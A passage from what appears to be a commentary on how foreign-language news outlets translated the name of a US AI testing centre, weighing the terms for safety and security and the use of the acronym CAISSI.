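The first four restore the idea of safety or security, but readers can't tell which the English journalist meant. The Spanish phrase is especially vague because *centro de seguridad* by itself could mean a room where guards monitor cameras. The Arabic editors described what the centre does instead of using *amn* or *salāma*. Reuters had done the same in English in October, with "US AI testing agency".

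The German, French and Spanish words arguably describe the centre better than the English "safety" does, though the translators did not intend this. *Sicherheit*, *sécurité* and *seguridad* cover both safety and security, and the centre's official mandate refers repeatedly to security but never to safety. Euronews's English summary gives cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of the risks the centre studies.

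None of these headlines translates the centre's official name or uses "Super Intelligence", although Giella reports that President Trump has described anyone who doesn't use the term as "the enemy". A literal translation, such as *Superintelligenz* in German, would have needed as much explanation as the English term. The German and French editors put the acronym CAISSI after their own description, so readers can look up the official name.
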